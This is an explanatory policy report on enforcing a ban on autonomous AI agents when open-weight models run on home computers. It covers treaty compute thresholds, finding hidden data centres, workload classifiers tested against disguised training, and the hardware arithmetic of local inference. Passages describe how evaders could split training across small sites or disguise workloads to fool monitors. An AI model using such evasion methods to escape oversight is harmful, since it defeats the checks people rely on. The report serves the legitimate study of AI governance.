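# Local AI on Personal Devices and the Enforcement of a Ban on Autonomous AI

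## What a ban on autonomous AI would prohibit

An autonomy ban would forbid AI systems from pursuing goals through chains of actions that no person has approved. AI that answers a question, translates a letter or picks out a tumour in a scan would stay legal. No country has such a ban, though researchers and a few legislators have proposed rules that come close. Enforcing a ban against a company that runs AI for millions of customers would be fairly ordinary regulatory work, since regulators could inspect its offices and records and question its staff. Enforcing it against a person running AI on a laptop at home would be much harder, because no company handles that person's requests and the program can run without anyone else knowing.

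### From a file of numbers to an agent

Almost all current AI uses neural networks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of billions or trillions of numbers that together perform some task well. These numbers are the model's weights, and training is the computation that produces them. A computer runs the network on examples, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the strongest models takes months in a large data centre. The finished weights are stored in a file. Running that file to get output is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

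Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can log it, refuse it or close the account. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of AI that runs on users' own machines, lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen among these open-weight models. The smaller ones can run on an ordinary personal computer (local inference), even without an internet connection. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies.

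A language model takes in text and puts out text, which does not by itself make it an agent. When someone asks a model on a laptop to draft an email declining an invitation, the program passes the request to the model and displays the draft it produces. The person can then edit the draft and decides whether to send it.

Now suppose the same person is going away for a week and wants the inbox handled. They install a program that has a goal ("answer routine messages, book meetings, flag anything urgent") and a set of tools, which are small functions that open a message, check the calendar or send a reply. The program gives the model the goal, a list of the tools and the subject lines of the new mail. The model still outputs only text, but in an agreed format, such as a line with the name of the tool for opening messages and the number 14. The program reads that line, opens message 14, adds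 its contents to the running text and calls the model again. The next output might have the program look up a free afternoon in the calendar, and the one after that might have it send a reply offering that time. This cycle, called the agent loop, continues until the output signals that the work is finished, and a timer can start it again an hour later. The model, loop and tools together make the agent, and the model's weights are the same as when it wrote the draft.

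*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, from plain output to full autonomy. The table lists these levels and adds email examples.

| Level | What the model's output controls | Example with email |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The program displays a draft |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The program files a message as urgent or routine |
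| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The program searches the calendar for a date |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | The program works through the inbox unattended |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | The program runs a freshly written script to reorganise the mailbox |

The paper's sample code for the multi-step agent is two short lines that tell the program to execute the next step as long as the process should continue. Real agent programs are longer, but the part that turns a chatbot into an agent is ordinary software that a competent programmer can write in an afternoon.

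### What the proposals would forbid

Mitchell and her co-authors work at Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes open-weight models. They object to the bottom row of the table, which they define as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They argue that at the other four levels, developers decide what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. Once an agent can create and run new code, it can open security holes that no developer foresaw. They see no clear benefit in going that far and accept "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. The inbox agent would therefore be acceptable with its fixed set of tools. It would arguably become unacceptable if it gained a tool that runs whatever code the model produces, unless something confined that code. Mitchell and her colleagues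 ask for agreed levels, reliable override systems and better methods of verification, but they don't draft a statute or say who would enforce one.

Aguirre's proposal is closer to a legal code. He worries about the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and most of his rules apply to systems that have all three. Until an international agreement lifts the limits, he would prohibit outright any model that takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train or runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Below those caps, developers of systems with all three properties would need government approval before training and would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if no one proved fault. Systems that are weak, narrow or "passive" could claim exemption from strict liability. Autonomy alone would not be forbidden. Self-driving cars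 would stay under existing rules, and a limited personal assistant that acts by itself would face lighter liability.

The difficulty lies in the definitions. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks without significant human oversight or can easily be made to. A passive system must be very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Adding an agent loop is a modest modification, so on a literal reading few capable general-purpose models would count as passive, whatever their owners did with them. Aguirre partly concedes this, acknowledging in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. Another note places responsibility on those who create, provide or host models and exempts end users, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is both host and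 end user.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to agents called "Scientist AI". The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and that removing any one of them removes most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances, because it would only estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right.

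The paper describes how a user could undo this by asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, having a separate program carry out the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. This is the inbox loop with a different model. Bengio and colleagues therefore want legislation and treaties as well as technical safeguards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mathematical treatment, but it leaves deliberate human misuse out of scope, and its guarantees do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agentic system. So even if every developer switched to non-agentic designs, an autonomy ban would still have to govern what people do with the finished model.

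Politicians have mostly proposed restrictions based on criteria other than autonomy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The test is whether a system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that meets this test would be illegal even if it only answered questions, while a modest inbox agent would be allowed under the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a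 non-profit with which Aguirre is affiliated, does address autonomy, but it calls for review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is not obvious. It would prohibit only certain designs, such as systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.

Two other American bills would accommodate agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying them safely, according to the news site Common Dreams. The AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to admit agents that a user has authorised "on the same terms as a user" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). None of the proposals, restrictive or permissive, is law.

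A general autonomy ban would thus go further than any of them, prohibiting both the multi-step agent that Mitchell and colleagues tolerate and the limited assistant that Aguirre would subject only to lighter liability. It would also need to define approval. The inbox program could require a click before every tool call, only before it sends something, or once at the start for the whole week's plan. The strictest version has little support, even among regulators. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that requiring human oversight of every action an agent takes is unlikely to be practical. She was speaking about financial firms, which employ people to oversee their systems. On a home computer, only the user can oversee the agent, and the user can remove the approval step by deleting a line or two of code.

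### A rare event and a common file

A cap on training would apply to large training runs, which are rare and hard to hide. Aguirre proposes that developers report any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what a thousand H100s (a common NVIDIA data-centre chip) compute in several months. Few organisations can afford that, and the specialised chips come from a handful of firms. This lends some support to his argument that limits on computation would not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance".

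That argument does not apply to a ban on autonomy, which would regulate how people use model weights that many of them may already have. The ban would apply when someone starts a program, which requires no purchase or permission and may finish running in minutes. Enforcers also cannot simply treat possession of the weights as the offence, because that would end lawful uses of the same weights. Sokhansanj describes researchers who use local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports, and lawyers who can use local AI to avoid sending privileged documents to an outside company.

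Existing rules offer little to build on. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls current practice "a governance of training" and finds that the European, American and British thresholds all leave inference unregulated (the American one has since lapsed). Ansari also lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and rates fifteen as already having some commercial technology behind them. But those ratings apply to large commercial providers. The study mentions models on consumer hardware only as a limit on its coverage, so the count is very weak evidence that these methods would work on a laptop.

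Sokhansanj had argued a year earlier that much writing on AI policy assumes, often without saying so, that the computers running AI sit in data centres, where a regulator can at least partly see them. Technical safety work similarly assumes that users cannot retrain a model to remove its safeguards and then run it out of reach. These assumptions hold reasonably well for a chatbot on a company's website but fail when the model's weights are on a private machine.

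Open weights alone do not hide a system. The full version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in early 2025, needs several servers in a data centre, and the investment and physical presence this involves make oversight easier. Oversight becomes harder when a useful model fits on hardware that people already own. Ansari's treatment of consumer devices suggests that the diagnosis still holds in 2026, although scholars are now more likely to acknowledge the omission than to overlook it.

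Sokhansanj also makes a stronger claim, that local AI "cannot be externally monitored without hacking into local systems". If that is right, a government that bans autonomous AI would have to either monitor personal devices or tolerate whatever runs on them. But the claim appears in a passage on the privacy benefits of local AI, and the review reports no attempt to detect a local model from outside. The claim also concerns only monitoring, and a ban can restrict autonomous AI in other ways.

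How could an enforcer detect a forbidden agent on a personal device when the same device may be running the same model legally? And could the ban be enforced without endpoint surveillance, meaning compulsory monitoring by software or the operating system of what happens on a user's own device? An enforcer might instead monitor network traffic, require limits built into chips, or control the distribution of model files. It might also turn to the email providers, banks and shops whose services an agent needs to get much done.

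## How large AI facilities are found, and where detection stops

Most methods for enforcing limits on AI target large training runs, and an enforcer of an autonomy ban would probably begin with the same methods. They are fairly good at detecting a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they already fail on systems much larger than the single graphics card in a gaming computer.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

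*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computation is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, which outsiders can detect. Governments can deny a buyer access to advanced chips. Laws can also refer to a specific number, the FLOP count.

AI chips come from very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, argues that this concentration would let inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

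Large numbers of chips also need large amounts of electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put it at about 150 MW once they include the other server parts and the network. Training runs can draw power for weeks. The same paper cites a record of Meta's Llama 3 405B training run that covers 54 days on 16,384 H100s.

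Outsiders can find large AI facilities using public information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation searches news, permits and other documents for an address, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Images from successive dates show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips, supplies its computing equipment with 237 MW and cost $9 billion.

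### Thresholds in force and proposed

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both rules relied on developers' own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures, so regulators could use the visibility of large training runs but mostly don't yet.

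*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter scheme, a treaty led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, so the treaty would ban companies from repeating some past training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four set numerical thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

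The draft has different rules for models that already exist. It would cap further training of them at 10²³ FLOP, but it would not try to stop people from running those with published weights, because Scher and colleagues say this would not be feasible. This concession is significant for an autonomy ban because they would accept very intrusive rules elsewhere, including restrictions on research.

To enforce the training limits, the treaty would require governments to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. At its rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on unregistered hardware would be impractically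 slow. Chips in different machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which hardly any home has. Scher and colleagues chose these numbers partly so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident.

The original definition measured a cluster only by its speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could therefore spread a training run over thousands of small sites, each under the limit, and link them over the internet. The treaty already prohibited this, but inspectors who came across one site would find a cluster of legal size, and its owner could deny any connection to the others.

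MIRI therefore extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The change affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the version of NVIDIA's older A100 that has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed. The amendment cuts the number of these chips allowed at one unregistered site from about fifty to sixteen. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles an evader's costs and multiplies the number of sites they need by five. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has attempted over the internet.

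Even the amended rule does not cover home computers. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so someone would need more than forty to exceed the memory limit.

### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break a treaty. They divide this work into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They then ask what happens to each problem as a violation requires less computation.

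Inspectors can still control monitored facilities effectively because they already know where the chips are, can check what each one is doing, and can cut the power as a last resort. This work becomes more expensive as the number of facilities grows, but remains possible. Inspectors can also still track new chips, because every chip is made in one of a few factories. A secret factory would become more practical if simpler chips were enough to violate the ban, though it would still be larger and easier to spot than the facilities using its chips.

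Inspectors searching for undeclared chips have no such starting point, so they have to recognise a facility from the outside. Smaller facilities are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, there are more ordinary buildings they could be mistaken for, and they employ fewer people who might reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine four sizes of facility.

A facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents is very hard to miss. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving sites that use this much power, such as aluminium smelters. Inspectors could visit every site with an unusually high load, including the smelters, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre.

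A facility with 10,000 AI chips draws about 10 MW and stands out in satellite images because it has so much cooling equipment for its size. It would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Electricity records are less useful, because a utility would notice the load but could not tell from its size that AI was the cause. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and chemical plants, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand.

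At 1,000, demand falls to about 1 MW, and air-cooled chillers replace the cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. The electricity records look like those of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centres worldwide that are at least this large to between 1,325 and 30,000.

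A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. It would not stand out in satellite images, because its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Nor would it stand out in electricity records, because a steady load of that size is unremarkable among millions of business customers.

The evidence for a boundary near 10 MW comes largely from one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four misses are too few to locate a boundary, and the sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW.

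Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one open study. It shows that facilities of that size can be detected, but a more thorough search might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose. The broader finding that smaller facilities are harder to detect has support beyond this test, because cooling equipment looks more ordinary as facilities shrink.

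In practice, people may miss sites well above 10 MW, because someone has to suspect a place before checking it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI has said that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch AI also thinks the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

Ownership records account for many chips whose locations are unknown. Of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% and identified the companies that own 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

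All of these estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. An operator who generates electricity on site would not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators deliberately hid their facilities, no one could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not studied concealment in depth, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which might stop enforcement before the technical limits do.

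### From a container to a gaming card

To find smaller clusters, MIRI's treaty would rely on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations. MIRI expects registering the largest clusters to take one day and registering those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents to take about two years. In the table below, the times for 1 to 100,000 H100-equivalents come from Scher and colleagues and assume that every chip runs at its rated speed. The last row extends their calculation using MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

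| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the treaty would have it registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |
| Typical home PC (0.1 to 0.3) | 1 to 3 years | About 100 to 300 years | Never |

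Scher and colleagues list no method for finding a single H100. It uses about 700 watts, which they compare to the consumption of an average American home. Koopmanschap and Barten consider nothing smaller than 100 H100-equivalents and exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They leave open whether people could use such hardware to break a treaty. Applying their findings to a gaming computer is therefore a small extrapolation. If a container with 100 data-centre chips shows nothing distinctive from the air, a computer under a desk won't either. Factory tracking would not help with a card that someone already owns. A household's electricity meter might reveal more than a satellite, but that calls for different evidence.

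None of this matters much yet for a treaty on training, because a home computer would take a century or more to complete a prohibited run. The treaty can ignore home computers until more efficient training methods greatly shorten that time. An autonomy ban could not set a similar minimum size for the hardware it covers, because an agent that sorts email on one graphics card would break the ban within minutes of starting, using about a millionth of the hardware in a large data centre.

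### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a facility, they still need to know what its chips are doing. Cloud companies already collect data on power, network traffic and chip use for billing, and software can use such data to classify the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 AI jobs. Later papers have treated this as the accuracy of detecting AI training, but separating training from everything else is a different task, and nobody running the recorded jobs was trying to fool the classifiers.

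In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Three studies have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. When it had not seen the hardest disguises before, it caught between 43% and 87% of the training they hid.

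Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Their detector caught 48% to 88% of training under the disguise that was hardest to detect, and at least 98% after they added a rule for that disguise.

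*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting AI training from the power supply of a whole facility. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Given a full day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise tested, with one false alarm per thousand runs. The tests used simulated power data, so no one yet knows how well the method would work at a real site.

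These results are encouraging for a treaty on training, but each method requires access that an enforcer would not have in a private home. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs a meter at a site that inspectors already know about, and Gargiulo and Kulp's needs equipment attached to the machine. Rahman and Tajdari's needs readings that the owner cannot falsify, which would take secure hardware that has yet to be built. Their classifier also recognised training on a laptop and two gaming cards, so training leaves physical traces on consumer hardware too, but an enforcer would still need trustworthy readings from someone else's computer. Rahman and Tajdari note that governance proposals generally leave consumer hardware out.

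An autonomy ban would also need a different classifier. All three studies looked for training and counted inference as non-training. An agent on a home computer runs inference, but so does a chatbot that answers one question at a time. None of the studies tried to distinguish the two, so even a perfect detector by their standards would not flag a forbidden agent.

### Why running a model is harder to control

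Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause AI development. If someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They focus on training because they want to stop development before that becomes necessary.

With current methods, a dangerous training run brings thousands of chips together, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings and act before the model exists. Once copies of the weights are circulating, an enforcer would have to watch many more machines and look more closely at each. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

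If a model needs a data centre to run, as the full DeepSeek-R1 does, inspectors could check inference there along with training, and the more invasive controls would not have to reach into people's homes. This would not work for a model that fits on a gaming card. MIRI's researchers have in mind a model that could cause a catastrophe, and they hope never to need controls on inference, but an autonomy ban would need them from its first day, even for an agent that only answers email.

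## What an agent needs in order to run on a personal computer

The agent loop and its tools can run on almost any computer, and only the model needs powerful hardware. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) mentions one agent program that uses less than 10 megabytes of memory and runs on a $10 computer, and another that runs on a $5 microcontroller. No useful language model fits on chips that small, so these programs must send their requests to a model on another machine.

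The software is easy to set up. Free programs can load a model's weights and accept requests in the format that OpenAI's paid service uses, so switching an agent written for that service to a local model takes little more than changing the address it sends requests to. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a download page for compressed copies of an open-weight model, includes sample code that gives the model access to the files on a user's desktop and tells it to organise them. Whether the model will run at home depends mainly on how much fast memory the computer has and how quickly its chip can read that memory.

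### Memory

Developers describe a model's size by its number of weights, which they also call parameters. A computer stores each weight in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

memory for the weights (bytes) = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, has 27 billion weights. They take up 54 GB at 16 bits each, which is more memory than any gaming card has, but about 15 GB at 4.5 bits each.

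The model also needs working memory. It handles text in tokens, which are pieces averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The program keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer, so an inbox agent needs the most memory late in a task, when the text includes every message it has opened.

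In Qwen3.6-27B the store grows unusually slowly because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep results for every token. The other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. Based on the layer sizes on Unsloth's page, the store grows by about 64 kilobytes per token if the program stores each number in 16 bits. Unsloth advises leaving room for at least 128,000 tokens, which would take about 8.6 GB. If all 64 layers kept results for every token, the same text would take about 34 GB.

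The weights and working memory together take up about 24 GB. According to 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, the page for another 4-bit version, a 24 GB card can hold 262,000 tokens of text. The setup on that page stores working memory at 8 bits instead of 16, and by the same arithmetic it would just about fit.

### Speed

To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight from memory, and it does only a little arithmetic with each. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the limit on speed is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second:

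maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists a power draw of 575 watts for the 32 GB gaming card. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123*, a product page from the computer builder Puget Systems, gives the card's memory bandwidth as 1,790 GB per second. Dividing that by the model's 15.2 GB gives a ceiling of about 118 tokens per second. A Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip has up to 128 GB of memory but reads it at 546 GB per second, so its ceiling for the same model is about 36 tokens per second. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which is too little to hold the model.

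Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read the working memory for each token. Reading 8.6 GB of it lowers the RTX 5090's maximum to about 75 tokens per second. If the agent averages 60, a task that requires 200,000 tokens of output would take about 56 minutes and, at the card's full 575 watts, use about 0.53 kilowatt-hours. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 16 cents.

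An output of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, most of which the user would never read. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before each answer by default, and its developers recommend allowing about 33,000 tokens for most queries. Six queries that each used this full allowance would produce about 200,000 tokens.

The example leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the computer, any time spent waiting for websites and, the largest omission, the time needed to read long inputs. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so this model needs about 54 billion FLOP per token, whether it is reading or writing. Reading is much faster than writing because the chip can process many input tokens in each pass through the weights, but an agent may have far more to read than to write.

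Suppose the inbox agent takes 100 steps, with an average of 50,000 tokens of text in its context at each step. A program that reprocessed all the text at every step would process 5 million input tokens. This would add 45 minutes if the card sustained 100 trillion FLOP per second, about 3% of the low-precision speed NVIDIA advertises. Programs can avoid most of that by keeping the working memory between steps, so that the chip processes only the new text. 88plug's suggested settings turn this on. Processing 100,000 new tokens would then take about a minute.

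The speed formula also assumes that the chip produces one token per pass through the weights. Qwen3.6 can predict several tokens ahead and check them in a single pass, which can raise its speed above the formula's ceiling when the predictions are right.

### Fitting more capable models on the same card

The 4.5 bits in the example come from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the program divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale factor for each group. The scale factors bring the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. A quantized model needs less memory, and it runs faster because the computer reads less data for each token.

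The rounding makes models somewhat less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of 10,000 questions. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step down, and the models used less than a third as much energy at 4 bits as at 16. On graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, slightly above the 48.5% of a 4-billion-weight model from the same family at 16 bits. The larger model also needed less memory, about 7 GB compared with 8. A home user with limited memory is therefore usually better off with a large model at low precision.

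Distillation reduces the number of weights instead. A developer has a large model answer many prompts, then trains a small model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek used R1's output to train versions of Llama and Qwen this way, as Sokhansanj describes. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1's 671 billion weights would take up about 377 GB, while the distilled version with 32 billion weights takes up 18 GB. In a table by Epoch AI, that version scores 62% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 47% for an earlier Qwen model of the same size. The distilled model gains some of R1's skill at reasoning, but it is too small to store as much knowledge.

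A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of weights, called experts, and a small network that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. All 35 billion must be in memory, so it needs more memory than the 27-billion-weight model. But the chip reads far fewer weights for each token, so the upper limit on its speed is about nine times higher.

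The table applies both formulas to an RTX 5090, leaving out working memory.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 16 | 54 GB | 54 GB | Does not fit |
| 27 billion weights | 8 | 27 GB | 27 GB | 66 |
| 27 billion weights | 4.5 | 15 GB | 15 GB | 118 |
| 14 billion weights, distilled | 4.5 | 8 GB | 8 GB | 227 |
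| 35 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | 4.5 | 20 GB | 1.7 GB | About 1,060 |

Other delays would keep the last model well below 1,060 tokens per second. But because it reads little data for each token, it can also use slower memory. Sokhansanj notes that a program can keep part of a mixture-of-experts model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on a graphics card. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may not mind the slower speed.

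### Models too large for a home computer

Epoch AI's table puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 1.8 trillion weights. Even at 4.5 bits each, a model of that size would take up about 1,000 GB, or the memory of 32 RTX 5090 cards, which is more than any ordinary home machine can hold. A program could leave the weights on a disk and read them as needed, but reading them all once would take 100 seconds at 10 GB per second. If the model used every weight for each token, the 200,000-token task would take nearly eight months.

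A small server can run much larger models than a gaming computer can. Osman (2026), the founder of a company that helps people run their own models, says in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that GLM 5.2 runs on a server with eight professional graphics cards or on a single NVIDIA workstation that fits under a desk. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active per token. The claim is plausible, because the model takes up about 420 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a Dell workstation with 748 GB of memory. That workstation would also be well below the 1,280 GB of accelerator memory at which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration.

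Such a server could also run several smaller agents at once, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. Osman describes running about 15 agents in parallel on eight older gaming cards, using a model with 27 billion weights, but doesn't report how fast they worked.

### Inference compared with training

Writing the example task's output takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, at 54 billion FLOP per token. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times as much. If the task also had to process the 5 million input tokens of the wasteful inbox program, the limit would still be more than three million times the task's total.

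Training requires about 6 FLOP per weight per token, because the computer must run the network and also calculate how to adjust each weight. Training a model with 27 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could therefore break the treaty's limit by training the model, even though anyone who later ran it at home would stay far below that limit.

An RTX 5090 generating 60 tokens per second would need about 10,000 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. It would perform roughly 3 trillion FLOP per second, about a thousandth of its advertised low-precision speed, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Counting FLOP would therefore greatly understate how heavily someone was using a home agent.

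Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI chips. Many of these could not run the example model, but even if all of them could and each completed the example task, writing the output would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, which is less than the treaty's limit for a single training run.

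### What local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied how much of the work now done in data centres could move to people's own machines. They ran more than 20 models on about a million queries, using hardware that ranged from a Mac to data-centre chips. About half the queries were real messages to ChatGPT, most of the rest were reasoning questions, and 38,500 came from two exam-style tests. The main experiments used models available by October 2025, and the local models used at most 20 billion weights per token.

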